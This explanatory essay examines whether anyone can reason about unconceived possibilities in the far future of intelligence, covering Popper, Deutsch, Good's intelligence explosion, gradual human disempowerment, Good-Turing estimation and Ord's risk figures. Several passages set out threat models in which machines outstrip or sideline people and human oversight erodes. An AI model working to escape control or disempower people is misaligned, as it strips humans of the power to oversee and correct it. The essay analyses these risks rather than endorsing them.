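# Reasoning about what no one has yet conceived in the long-term future of intelligence

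## What unknown unknowns are, and why the future of intelligence has many

An unknown unknown is something that matters to a question but that nobody considering the question has thought of. A known unknown is a gap people are aware of. A patient waiting for a test result, for example, doesn't know what it will be but knows it is coming. The long-term future of intelligence, meaning what minds of any kind might become and do over centuries or longer, has plenty of both. Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone can reason usefully about the unknown unknowns. The disagreement matters in practice because some of them want to make choices now for the sake of that future.

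Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing on 12 February 2002. Asked about the lack of evidence that Iraq's government was supplying terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction, he distinguished between what we know, what we know we do not know, and "the ones we don't know we don't know", which he thought tended to cause the most difficulty. People in US defence procurement had used the term since the late 1960s for the technical problems that turn up in building a complex weapon, and some shortened it to "unk-unks".

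Rumsfeld's unknown unknowns were things that officials in Washington had not thought of, but someone in Baghdad may have known them. The unknown unknowns in the far future of intelligence are possibilities that have not occurred to anyone alive.

### Three ways to miss a possibility

In ordinary uncertainty, the list of possibilities is complete and only the probabilities are in doubt. A gambler whose die may be loaded knows it has six faces but not the chance of rolling a six. With a complete list, one can work out an act's expected value, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. If an act has outcomes worth 10, 0 and −5, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its expected value is 4. When the evidence does not support a single probability, some people use an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities such as "between 0.4 and 0.6", but the list of possibilities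 is still complete.

Unawareness is a different condition, in which someone has not thought of some relevant possibilities, or has thought of them only in outline.

People can conceive of a scientific explanation of consciousness only in outline. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists consciousness, along with quantum gravity and ethics, among the subjects that people know they do not fully understand. A forecaster can estimate the probability that someone will explain consciousness. But some explanations would imply that certain computer programs can suffer and others would imply that none can. The futures in which someone explains consciousness therefore differ enormously in how good or bad they are, and a forecaster could have the probability exactly right and still have no idea what value to assign to the event.

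An unconceived possibility is one that nobody has thought of yet but that people could understand if someone explained it. Examples have to come from the past, because naming a present one would mean someone had thought of it. In 1925, for instance, nobody had thought of DNA fingerprinting. A detective who already compared fingerprints could have understood the idea after a short lesson on heredity. But no list of future police methods from that year included it, and the detective had no estimate of its probability, not even a mistaken one.

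When someone thinks of a new possibility, the resulting change in their beliefs is called awareness growth. Ordinary learning rules out possibilities, as when seeing a die land eliminates five of its faces, whereas awareness growth adds one. Because the old probabilities already summed to one, some of them have to fall to give the new possibility any probability.

An unconceivable possibility is one that human minds could not grasp even if someone explained it. People disagree about whether any exist. Nobody can give an example, only describe one from the outside. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible culture that machines make mostly for one another, which might come to contain meanings that people can "neither fully understand nor meaningfully engage with". Perhaps such a culture would only be too fast and too large for people to follow, in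 which case a patient explainer could still help. If it were truly beyond them, no explanation would let people fill in that blank on the list of possibilities.

People usually repair an incomplete list by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of", so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the person in the earlier example gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 and scales the other three down to fit. The expected value of the act is now 3.6 + 0.1*x*, where *x* is the average value of outcomes that nobody has described. If *x* is below −36, the act is expected to do more harm than good, and the original list contains no information about whether *x* is that low.

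A crucial consideration, a term associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a single idea or fact that, once noticed, would reverse a judgement about what is best to do. Even someone who has missed no crucial consideration can face cluelessness, which means having reasons on both sides about an act's long-run effects and no principled way to weigh them. Unawareness is one common cause of cluelessness, but the two are distinct, since a person may know that their list of considerations is incomplete and still think the known ones settle the matter.

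### How people might cease to be needed

The possibilities for the future of intelligence are hard to list because they involve machines taking over the work of having ideas, perhaps until no one needs people for anything. Two well-known accounts describe how that could happen, and "redundant" means something different in each.

The older account comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people could, that machine could design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that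 it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes this condition, but the line sometimes circulates without it, for instance in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. The machine Good imagined would now be called a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human performance in almost every field.

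Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. The machine only needs to be better than people at designing machines, even if it is poor at poetry. The explosion is also less certain than Good's word "unquestionably" implies, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, and progress could level off. His conclusion about inventors would still hold, because a machine that is modestly better than human designers and cheap enough to run would remove the need for them.

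Good's argument implies that people would no longer be needed as inventors, but it implies nothing about who would hold power. People could still invent for pleasure, and if the machine stayed docile they might live extremely well.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower way for people to lose power, which requires neither a sudden jump in ability nor a plot by the machines. They start by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they cannot run without people. Consumers have money to spend mainly because employers need their work; labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which pushed them towards public schooling and wider political rights. Even harmful ideologies were limited, because one that destroyed its believers had nobody left to spread it.

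AI weakens each of these ties by offering a cheaper or better substitute. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not. The firms that gain can then spend money to influence law and public opinion, which makes further substitution easier. People can still vote, strike and boycott for a while, but these actions have less effect as fewer institutions depend on the people taking them.

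A person is redundant in this sense when no institution needs their labour, taxes, consent or attention, and they lose influence as a result. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher form of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get land, energy and food in an economy that looks wealthy by the usual measures.

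States already look after some people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners. This is weak evidence about a state that needs nobody, because pensioners vote and live among workers who expect to become pensioners. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, raises a different doubt: these accounts all assume that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. If progress stopped while people were still doing a good part of the work, they would keep much of their bargaining power.

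### How much of AI research AI was doing by late 2026

Good's process had partly begun by then. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of its own research its Claude models do. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did not run entirely on its own in any of it.

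Anthropic got these numbers by drawing about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorting them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff and models had done the work, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. A grader from the same model family as the worker may share its blind spots, so the 26% is less reliable than it looks. Shared blind spots are less likely to explain the steep rise since February, provided the company graded both months the same way.

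Outside measurements support this. The evaluation group METR tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original plot. The November 2026 update added far longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

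METR also looked inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite these numbers in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and moved their own forecast earlier as a result. They now think that, barring a deliberate slowdown, at some point in 2027 a company would probably rather keep its automated researchers than the best human team working without AI. That would be redundancy in Good's sense, at least for one profession. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the evidence for the estimate.

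AI models' judgement has lagged behind. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So in late 2026, judging which new research ideas were worth having was still largely a human job.

### Why new ideas are hard to list in advance

Most forecasting deals with processes whose possible outcomes a forecaster can list in advance. For example, a population may grow or shrink, and a comet may return or break up. Research adds new possibilities to the list, and a forecaster can't fully describe them beforehand, because fully describing a discovery due in 2090 would mean making it today.

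That has been true for as long as people have done research, and a faster process makes it worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year and that the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI contributes about as much research effort as humans do, they expect a century of technical progress in under ten years. They illustrate this by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. Physicists then discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. Many of the century's upheavals, they write, were "not even close to foreseeable", even for someone trying hard. They add that new concepts are harder to predict than new machines, and that the technologies nobody has imagined "might be most of them", though this is a guess because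 nobody can count those technologies.

New ideas also change whatever produces the next ones. I. J. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A forecaster who misses one invention also misses the new questions it raises, so the omissions accumulate.

The slower route also removes a constraint that forecasters rely on. At present a new product, law or song has to find people who want it and can make some sense of it, which rules out a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy eventually devoted to calculations that people cannot understand, for goals that have nothing to do with people. Their account implies, though they do not say so, that if inventions no longer have to suit people, knowledge of people will be much less useful for predicting them.

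Some of what lies ahead can still be anticipated. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to be uneven, faster in mathematics and computer science and slower where progress depends on expensive experiments. They also treat the speed of light as a limit on how fast anyone could settle other stars, no matter how intelligent they are. And many things nobody has thought of will turn out not to matter.

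People have drawn five conclusions from this predicament. Some hold that such developments cannot be foretold, because foreseeing a new idea would already mean having it. Others think people can assign a probability to the unconceived without being able to say what it contains. A third view is that unawareness leaves long-range choices undecided, because nobody has good grounds to think the unseen effects favour one act over another. Some would leave the question to wiser successors, human or artificial, and focus on making sure they get the chance to answer it. Others favour disciplined speculation, which means proposing or exploring hypotheses without yet having evidence that they are true. They expect it to find at least a few of the possibilities everyone has missed.

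## The view that future discoveries cannot be foretold

The best-known argument that nobody can foretell future discoveries comes from Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science. His target was "historicism", his name for theories that claim to find laws or patterns in history and use them to predict its course. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism was a leading example. When Popper published *The Poverty of Historicism* as a book in 1957, he thought its chapters showed historicism to be a poor method without refuting it. He put a refutation in the preface, in five steps:

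1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is misconceived.

In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) illustrates the step from the premises to the third line with the example of Thomas Malthus. Malthus, an English economist, warned around 1800 that population would outrun the food supply. He used the best knowledge of his day, but his forecast failed because he could not have taken into account later advances in farming and birth control.

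Popper found the second premise convincing in itself. If knowledge grows at all, he argued, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", as the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him. He admitted that this was not a logical proof, but he also published a formal one in *The Open Universe* (1982), which concludes that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine predicting on Monday what it will conclude on Friday would have to get through the same reasoning faster than it can reason. The biologist John Maynard Smith, in his London Review of Books review, *The Open Universe*, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper extended the result to whole societies,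 which he thought equally unable to predict their own future knowledge.

Popper's proof is about self-prediction, so it doesn't rule out one mind predicting another's discoveries. A teacher often knows what a pupil will work out next week. Similarly, a superintelligence might without contradiction foresee what human physicists would find over the next century. But neither the superintelligence nor a society that included it could foresee its own discoveries. Popper's limit therefore applies to discoveries at the frontier of knowledge, whether humans or machines make them.

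Popper also limited his conclusion. He allowed that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and claimed only that nobody can predict history to the extent that new knowledge affects it. McDonough sees a gap in the argument, because its first premise is about human knowledge in general and its second only about science. He imagines a thirteen-year-old thief who learns where crime leads and sincerely promises to reform. The boy's uncle, a policeman for 35 years, expects him to steal again, and he does. McDonough uses the case to defend Oswald Spengler, the German writer who claimed to sense the destinies of whole cultures, but he gives little reason to think that anyone has such a sense. The boy's relapse supports the more modest claim that some human traits survive new knowledge, and that a forecaster can rely on them until people learn how to change them.

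### The wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retold Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981) as a story set in the Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the first person describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it. MacIntyre thinks the same holds for any radically new idea.

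The wheel suits this argument unusually well, because anyone who can describe a wheel is most of the way to making one. But Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions that some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker could also have predicted, without any concept of a wheel, that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. That prediction would have come true, but it would have given no hint of watermills or clocks.

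McDonough quotes Popper's key sentence with "know today", while the blog post has "anticipate today". The difference matters because, by definition, nobody can know today what people will first know tomorrow, but people can sometimes anticipate it. In the 1840s, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unseen planet ought to be, before anyone knew it existed. Johann Galle then found Neptune there.

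A defender of Popper could reply that the calculation was itself the discovery. But if every successful prediction counts as an early discovery, nothing could ever be an example of a predicted discovery, and the claim is true only because of how its defenders use the word "discovery". *Popper and the Course of History* makes a similar objection. Its main complaint is that Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge people do not have yet, which makes it true by definition that they do not have it. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know answers they don't know. It doesn't follow that the exam contains any such questions.

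The complaint is right about the logic, but it barely weakens Popper's practical conclusion. The Mises Wire article accepts that things nobody knows now will probably influence history, since they always have. Its second objection is more damaging. Even if nobody can foresee every important development, someone might foresee one, and a Marxist only needs to be right about capitalism. A defender of Popper can answer that unforeseen knowledge might upset any given forecast. McDonough's example is Marx, whose own books taught capitalists which weaknesses to repair. But this reply shows only that a single long-range forecast is risky, whereas Popper called such forecasts impossible "for strictly logical reasons".

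The philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz defended the argument against several critics in 2004, but concluded that it rests on a weak form of historicism itself. This historicism probably enters through the first premise. To say anything about the future, Popper has to assume that knowledge will keep growing and keep mattering, which is a forecast about the long run of history. The forecast is very plausible, but if research stopped for good after some catastrophe, the future might become much easier to predict.

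### Prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, took Popper's argument further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. By a good explanation he means one that is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts.

Popper had drawn a similar contrast between eclipses and revolutions. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and human society is neither. Deutsch thinks that even astronomical forecasts depend on what people will learn. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, he pointed out that forecasts of the orbit of Mars assume that nobody will move the planet. Whether anyone does will depend on many kinds of future knowledge, including moral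 and political knowledge. The forecast is still good, because moving Mars would take extreme changes in the human condition. By the same reasoning, it becomes less reliable over longer periods. Nobody is likely to move Mars this century, but over a million years a civilisation might take it apart for building material.

Deutsch's other main example is energy. Someone forecasting energy supplies in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and nobody knew that it could be a source of power. If the forecaster had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming, they might have concluded that people would burn much less coal and that carbon dioxide would never build up in the air. They would still have been wrong, because an environmental movement that nobody in 1900 could have foreseen turned against nuclear power. Knowing one correct fact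 about a future discovery can make a forecast worse if the forecaster doesn't know about the other discoveries and changes of opinion surrounding it.

Deutsch applies the distinction to his own work. Walker asked him about a passage in the book on humans achieving immortality within a few lifetimes, which sounds like prophecy. Deutsch couldn't remember the wording, but said he had made a mistake if he had written it as a forecast with a date. He was prepared to defend the claim that nothing in known biology or physics sets a fixed limit on how long people can live. A claim that nothing known forbids something can be well founded even when nobody has any idea whether it will happen.

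Deutsch is much stricter than most forecasters about what can be predicted. He holds, in a sentence quoted by Zender, that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will significantly affect the result. His reason is that people in 1900 had not thought of the internet at all, rather than thinking it unlikely.

### What forecasters can still say

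People often want to know things about future discoveries other than their content. A government preparing for rapid progress in AI, for example, would like to know whether big discoveries are coming, how quickly, in which fields, and what no discovery could make possible. Neither Popper's argument nor MacIntyre's rules out answers to these questions.

Predicting that discoveries will come is easy because the forecast can be vague. The prediction that physicists will learn something new about dark matter by 2100 is nearly certain to be true, but it is also nearly useless. A prediction that named the kind of particle dark matter consists of would be very useful and much more likely to be wrong. Forecasters can usually lower the risk of error by leaving out detail, and the details they leave out first are the ones that determine whether a discovery would be good or bad for people.

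Forecasts of speed can be more informative. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a century's progress in under ten years without naming any invention, and METR names none in its time horizons. Popper would have warned that these forecasts rest on trends, and that a trend, unlike a law of nature, can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. A careful forecaster therefore states the conditions, such as companies continuing to find enough money and chips. The forecast is then a conditional prediction of the kind Popper accepted, and people can check it against events.

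Predictions about research fields work best when there is a reason behind them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be uneven across fields because faster thinking doesn't speed up an expensive experiment. In Deutsch's terms, this is a prediction rather than a prophecy because it follows from an explanation. A new idea could still prove it wrong, for instance by making some of the experiments unnecessary.

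Forecasts based on physical limits last the longest, if the physics is right. A commenter on *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a forum post about a talk Deutsch gave in 2011, uses one such limit to argue that Malthus may be right in the end. A population can grow exponentially, but a civilisation that spreads no faster than light can reach a volume of space that grows at most with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually overtakes any cube. Better farming or rockets would not change this. But people could decide to have fewer children, so the argument shows only that exponential growth has to stop, not whether famine or choice will stop it.

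### Minds greater than the forecaster's

Popper's argument requires only that somebody learns something new, so it works even if everyone is equally clever. Another argument starts from a difference in intelligence. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, described how novelists trying to write about the far future felt "an opaque wall" across it, because the characters would have to be more intelligent than their author.

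Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, uses chess to make the point more exact. You cannot always predict a stronger player's next move, because if you could, you would play equally well by making that move yourself. Yet you can be confident that the stronger player will beat you. The moves of an opponent who plays at random are just as hard to predict, but you expect to win. Being unable to predict someone's actions is therefore compatible with opposite expectations about the outcome. The expectations differ here because you know that the strong player has a goal and is good at achieving it.

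The people who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew that it would try to win but not which moves it would make. Yampolskiy (2019) notes this in *Unpredictability of AI* and offers a short proof that people cannot accurately predict the decisions of any superintelligence either. If a person could predict them, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which the definition of superintelligence rules out.

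At most, the proof shows that one cannot predict every decision. Even a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one is legal, and will often guess right when a grandmaster has just lost a queen and can take the opponent's in return. Yampolskiy accepts this, saying that people may still do better than chance. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on systems whose exact behaviour can be found only by running them step by step. They found that some of these systems become predictable when one looks only at the large-scale pattern.

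It is less clear how far the chess example applies to the long-term future, for two reasons. First, the rules of chess define winning, so anyone who knows them knows the goal, whereas nobody knows what future minds will want. Second, a beginner can list every legal move in any position and is unsure only which is best, which is ordinary uncertainty. A superintelligence might succeed by doing something nobody had listed as an option. Yampolskiy quotes a description of agents that win using options people "didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand" even after a glimpse of them. If no explanation would ever help, those options would be unconceivable in the strict sense. He also repeats a historical argument for taking such possibilities seriously, which is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of the twentieth, although their brains were the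 same as ours.

Several writers think people can nonetheless say a good deal about such minds. Bostrom, in a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes at length, expects a superintelligence to spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing superintelligences to follow some of the rules of economic rationality. He also suggests working out what a superintelligence's creators will value, since a powerful enough mind would arrange the world to fit its values. The physicist Michael Nielsen would start from the laws of physics and rule out what they forbid.

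These suggestions are not equally strong. Many goals require energy and materials, so the prediction of expansion holds for many different minds, although a mind content with one planet would be an exception. Predicting values is harder. What the creators of a superintelligence want may depend on ideas about ethics that nobody has had yet, and Popper's argument applies to ethical ideas as much as to physics. Even a correct guess about values might reveal little about the outcome, just as you can know that White will win a chess game without knowing the final position. If the future belongs to minds that have no need of people, such a guess might not reveal whether people will survive, which is what they most want to know.

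### Whether prophecy leans towards pessimism

Deutsch thinks prophecy is not only unreliable but also biased towards bad outcomes, though the rest of the argument does not obviously support the claim of bias. Forecasters can extend today's problems into the future, but they can't include solutions that nobody has found. Malthus, for example, had figures for population growth but no way to include the farming methods that would feed the extra people. Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* describes prophecy as based on an inability to imagine future knowledge, and Deutsch thinks the knowledge that people fail to imagine would mostly have helped them.

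The post about Deutsch's talk raises the question of how anyone can know which way forecasts will be wrong if the future is unknowable. A commenter adds that it is inconsistent to expect the future to be better than you expect. Someone who thinks their estimates are too gloomy should raise them until they no longer think so, perhaps by giving some probability to "a technology that does away with this problem".

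Deutsch can answer part of this, because people can know that a method is biased without knowing the right answer. A statistician can tell that a census that leaves out everyone without an address will give too low a number, even without knowing the true population. But the statistician can also estimate how many people the census missed and add them. Similarly, if Deutsch knows that forecasts leave out solutions, a forecaster could raise the estimate of how well things will go. That would be a probability judgement about the effects of new knowledge, which he says nobody can make.

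Deutsch's claim also depends on the solutions that forecasters miss outweighing the problems they miss. Someone in 1900 could not have listed either nuclear power or nuclear weapons. In Deutsch's energy example, the forecaster who learns about nuclear power ends up too optimistic about carbon dioxide. He also told Walker that nineteenth-century speculators about the future were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it. He thinks speculation turned gloomy in the twentieth century because intellectual fashion changed. If so, the pessimism comes from a particular culture and not from the logic of predicting new knowledge.

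Deutsch's view depends on new knowledge doing more good than harm overall. Bostrom has compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it. Deutsch replies that each good discovery also reduces the number of black balls, because fundamental knowledge protects people against dangers they have not thought of. He says that many past civilisations died because they lacked a little knowledge about hygiene or farming, and that none died from having too much science.

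That record is real, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If a discovery had ever wiped out everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Until the twentieth century, no civilisation had weapons that could have destroyed all the others, so most of history could not have contained a counterexample. The record also comes from a period when people did the searching, mostly for solutions to their own problems. If machines do most of the discovering for institutions that no longer need people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, knowledge could still solve problems faster than it creates them, but the problems solved would no longer be human ones. Deutsch might answer that people can understand anything that can be understood, so they need never drop out of the search. But understanding a solution would not by itself give people the power to decide which problems the machines work on.

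## The view that the unconceived can be given a probability

Builders often add 10% to an estimate for problems they haven't thought of. They can't describe the problems, but they know from earlier jobs that there will be some and roughly what they will cost. People who think the unconceived can have a probability want to make the same kind of allowance for the future in general. They can accept that nobody can describe a future discovery without making it, because they don't think anyone needs the description to bet sensibly. Deutsch disagrees, because he thinks nobody can give a probability to an outcome that depends significantly on new knowledge.

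### The catch-all and its two numbers

An expected-value calculation that includes the catch-all needs a probability and a value for it. Let *p* be the probability of the catch-all, *K* the expected value of an act over the possibilities on the list, and *x* the average value of the act if something off the list happens. The act's expected value is then (1 − *p*)*K* + *px*. In the earlier example, where *K* was 4 and *p* was 0.1, the threshold for *x* was −36. With the same *K*, the threshold is −396 if *p* is 0.01 and −4 if *p* is 0.5.

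Comparing two acts takes less information, because a decision-maker needs to estimate only the difference between their values of *x*. Suppose a rival act has a *K* of 3 and the same *p* of 0.1. The original act is ahead by 0.9 on the listed possibilities, so the catch-all reverses the order only if the original act does worse than its rival by more than 9 when something unlisted happens. If the unlisted events would affect both acts equally, they cancel out. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give the example that someone choosing a pension can ignore the possibility of a meteorite that kills everyone whichever fund they pick. Some philosophers think nobody has grounds for estimating even the difference when the choice concerns the far future.

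Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all covering every unlisted possibility makes sense. To define "everything else", a person would need some idea of the full set of possibilities, including ones they can't describe. They accept a more modest "subjective catch-all", which stands for possibilities that a person suspects they have missed and may later be able to spell out. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without picturing a collision or a flock of swooping magpies. They think a subjective catch-all is the same kind of phrase, only more abstract.

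The modest version is incomplete when the subject is minds far greater than ours. If some possibilities are unconceivable, no human will ever be able to spell them out, so a subjective catch-all does not cover them, however high its probability.

It is also hard to know how evidence should change a catch-all's probability. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, uses how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. But nobody knows how likely an experimental result would be if the correct theory were one that no one has proposed. People have therefore looked for indirect ways to estimate the catch-all's probability.

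### Counting the points that only one person made

One method came out of wartime codebreaking. While working together on German naval codes at Bletchley Park, Alan Turing and I. J. Good needed to estimate the frequency of items they had not yet seen. Good, who later described the ultraintelligent machine, published the method in 1953 and credited Turing with the idea. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

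Suppose a foundation asks several reviewers to list the considerations that bear on a decision about AI. Their lists contain 60 entries in total, 15 of which make a point that no other entry makes. Whichever entry had come last, it would have added something new only if it was one of those 15. So the chance that the next entry will be new is about 15/60, or 0.25.

The method can work well when the source is steady. Shakespeare's known works run to 884,647 words, and 14,376 different words appear in them only once, so about 1.6% of the words in a newly discovered work should be ones that don't appear in the known works. In 1985 Gary Taylor attributed a 429-word poem to Shakespeare. The statisticians Ronald Thisted and Bradley Efron calculated that it should contain about seven new words, and it contained nine. The estimate was close, though many scholars doubt that Shakespeare wrote the poem.

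The reviewers' 0.25 is the probability that the next consideration mentioned will be one they missed, not the share of all considerations that they missed. Ten missing considerations would produce it if each had a 2.5% chance of being mentioned next, and so would a thousand with a 0.025% chance each. The calculation also ignores how much a consideration matters. Steele and Stefánsson mention related work by Sandy Zabell on problems such as meeting an unrecognised species, where the probabilities do not depend on what the new kinds turn out to be. Such methods therefore need no description of what is missing, but they also give the same answer whether the missing item is a minor detail or a crucial consideration.

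The Good-Turing estimate assumes that each observation comes independently from the same source. Reviewers who have read the same books are not independent. If they discussed their points before writing their lists, every consideration might appear on at least two lists. The estimate would then fall to zero, even if the discussion had produced no new ideas.

A more serious limit is that the source contains only what reviewers can name. If a hundred detectives had listed future police methods in 1925, their lists would have given a reasonable estimate of the chance that another detective would add a new one. DNA fingerprinting could not have affected that estimate, because no detective could have named it. The method mostly estimates how many ideas similar people have that the group has not heard, which is closer to Rumsfeld's situation than to the far future's. It is still useful for deciding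 when to stop asking. If a quarter of what the next reviewer mentions is likely to be new, the foundation should probably ask more people.

### What 2,000 centuries of survival show

Survival records avoid the problem of naming, because people can survive a danger without knowing that it exists. Modern humans have been around for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been the same in every century, *r*, the chance of surviving them all would have been (1 − *r*)^2000. For a risk of 0.15% a century, this is about 0.05, so at any higher risk humans would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of lasting this long.

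This upper limit applies to all natural causes together, including ones nobody has imagined. If a kind of stellar event that astronomers have never noticed could sterilise the Earth, the 0.15% already includes the risk from it. Neither Good-Turing nor a panel of experts can provide a comparable limit.

The calculation fails if the risk changes. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, dates the first man-made risk of extinction to the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. By the same one-in-twenty standard, the eight decades of survival since then rule out only a constant risk above about 97% a century. We have no record of survival in a world where machines do most of the research.

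In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord argues from humanity's survival record that natural risks of extinction are very low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a blog post about the book, reports that he thinks the argument doesn't apply neatly to natural pandemics, because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread, and that it works better for extinction than for a collapse or dystopia from which people never recover. It therefore provides little reassurance about people becoming redundant, since humanity might survive for another 2,000 centuries even if no institution needed people.

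Some people object to treating survival as evidence because only survivors can look back, a problem that also weakens Deutsch's record of past civilisations. One reply is that the length of our survival is still evidence. If the risk had been 1% a century, about 95% of species like ours would have died out within 300 centuries. If their populations stayed steady, about 95% of all the individuals who ever lived in them would have lived in those first 300 centuries, so someone living in century 2,000 would be extremely unusual. This reply assumes that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives, which philosophers dispute. Fossils provide evidence without that assumption, because humans can observe the extinction of other species. Mammal species typically last around a million years, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.01% a century, well below the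 limit.

### Judging the unforeseen directly

Some researchers have simply judged how likely an unforeseen risk is. Bostrom listed ways in which intelligent life from Earth might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability, and put "something unforeseen" seventh, behind nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence but ahead of natural disease and asteroid impacts. He argued that it would be foolish to feel confident that people had already thought of every significant risk, and offered the order as a basis for discussion.

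An entry's position in such a list depends on how finely the author divides the others. Bostrom lists deliberate and accidental misuse of nanotechnology separately, in first and sixth place. Merging them would move the unforeseen up to sixth without any change in his beliefs about it. The list also puts some unforeseen dangers under another heading. His eighth entry, physics disasters, concerns him mainly because physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so the real danger may be one that nobody has described.

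Ord estimated the chance that various risks would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a hundred years. He put unforeseen man-made risks at about 1 in 30. He gave about 1 in 50 for a group of other man-made risks, including nanotechnology and dystopias, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. By these estimates, dangers nobody has identified are more than thirty times as likely as nuclear war to destroy that potential, and they make up about a fifth of his total risk of 1 in 6.

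Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which for unforeseen risks gives a range from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 90. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that range surprisingly narrow, and suggests it may be right to still be unsure of the order of magnitude even after years of research. A commenter on the post adds that nobody can check Ord's accuracy on such events, because there are too few of them and many are very unlikely or far off. One could only test his judgement on other questions and hope it carries over.

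The post also raises a doubt about what Ord's 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence" covers. He mentions that people might gradually hand over more and more power to AI systems, but it is unclear whether the 1 in 10 includes this. That makes the unforeseen harder to estimate as well. A catch-all entry covers whatever the other entries leave out, so readers who don't know what the AI entry includes can't tell which new ideas about AI would count as unforeseen.

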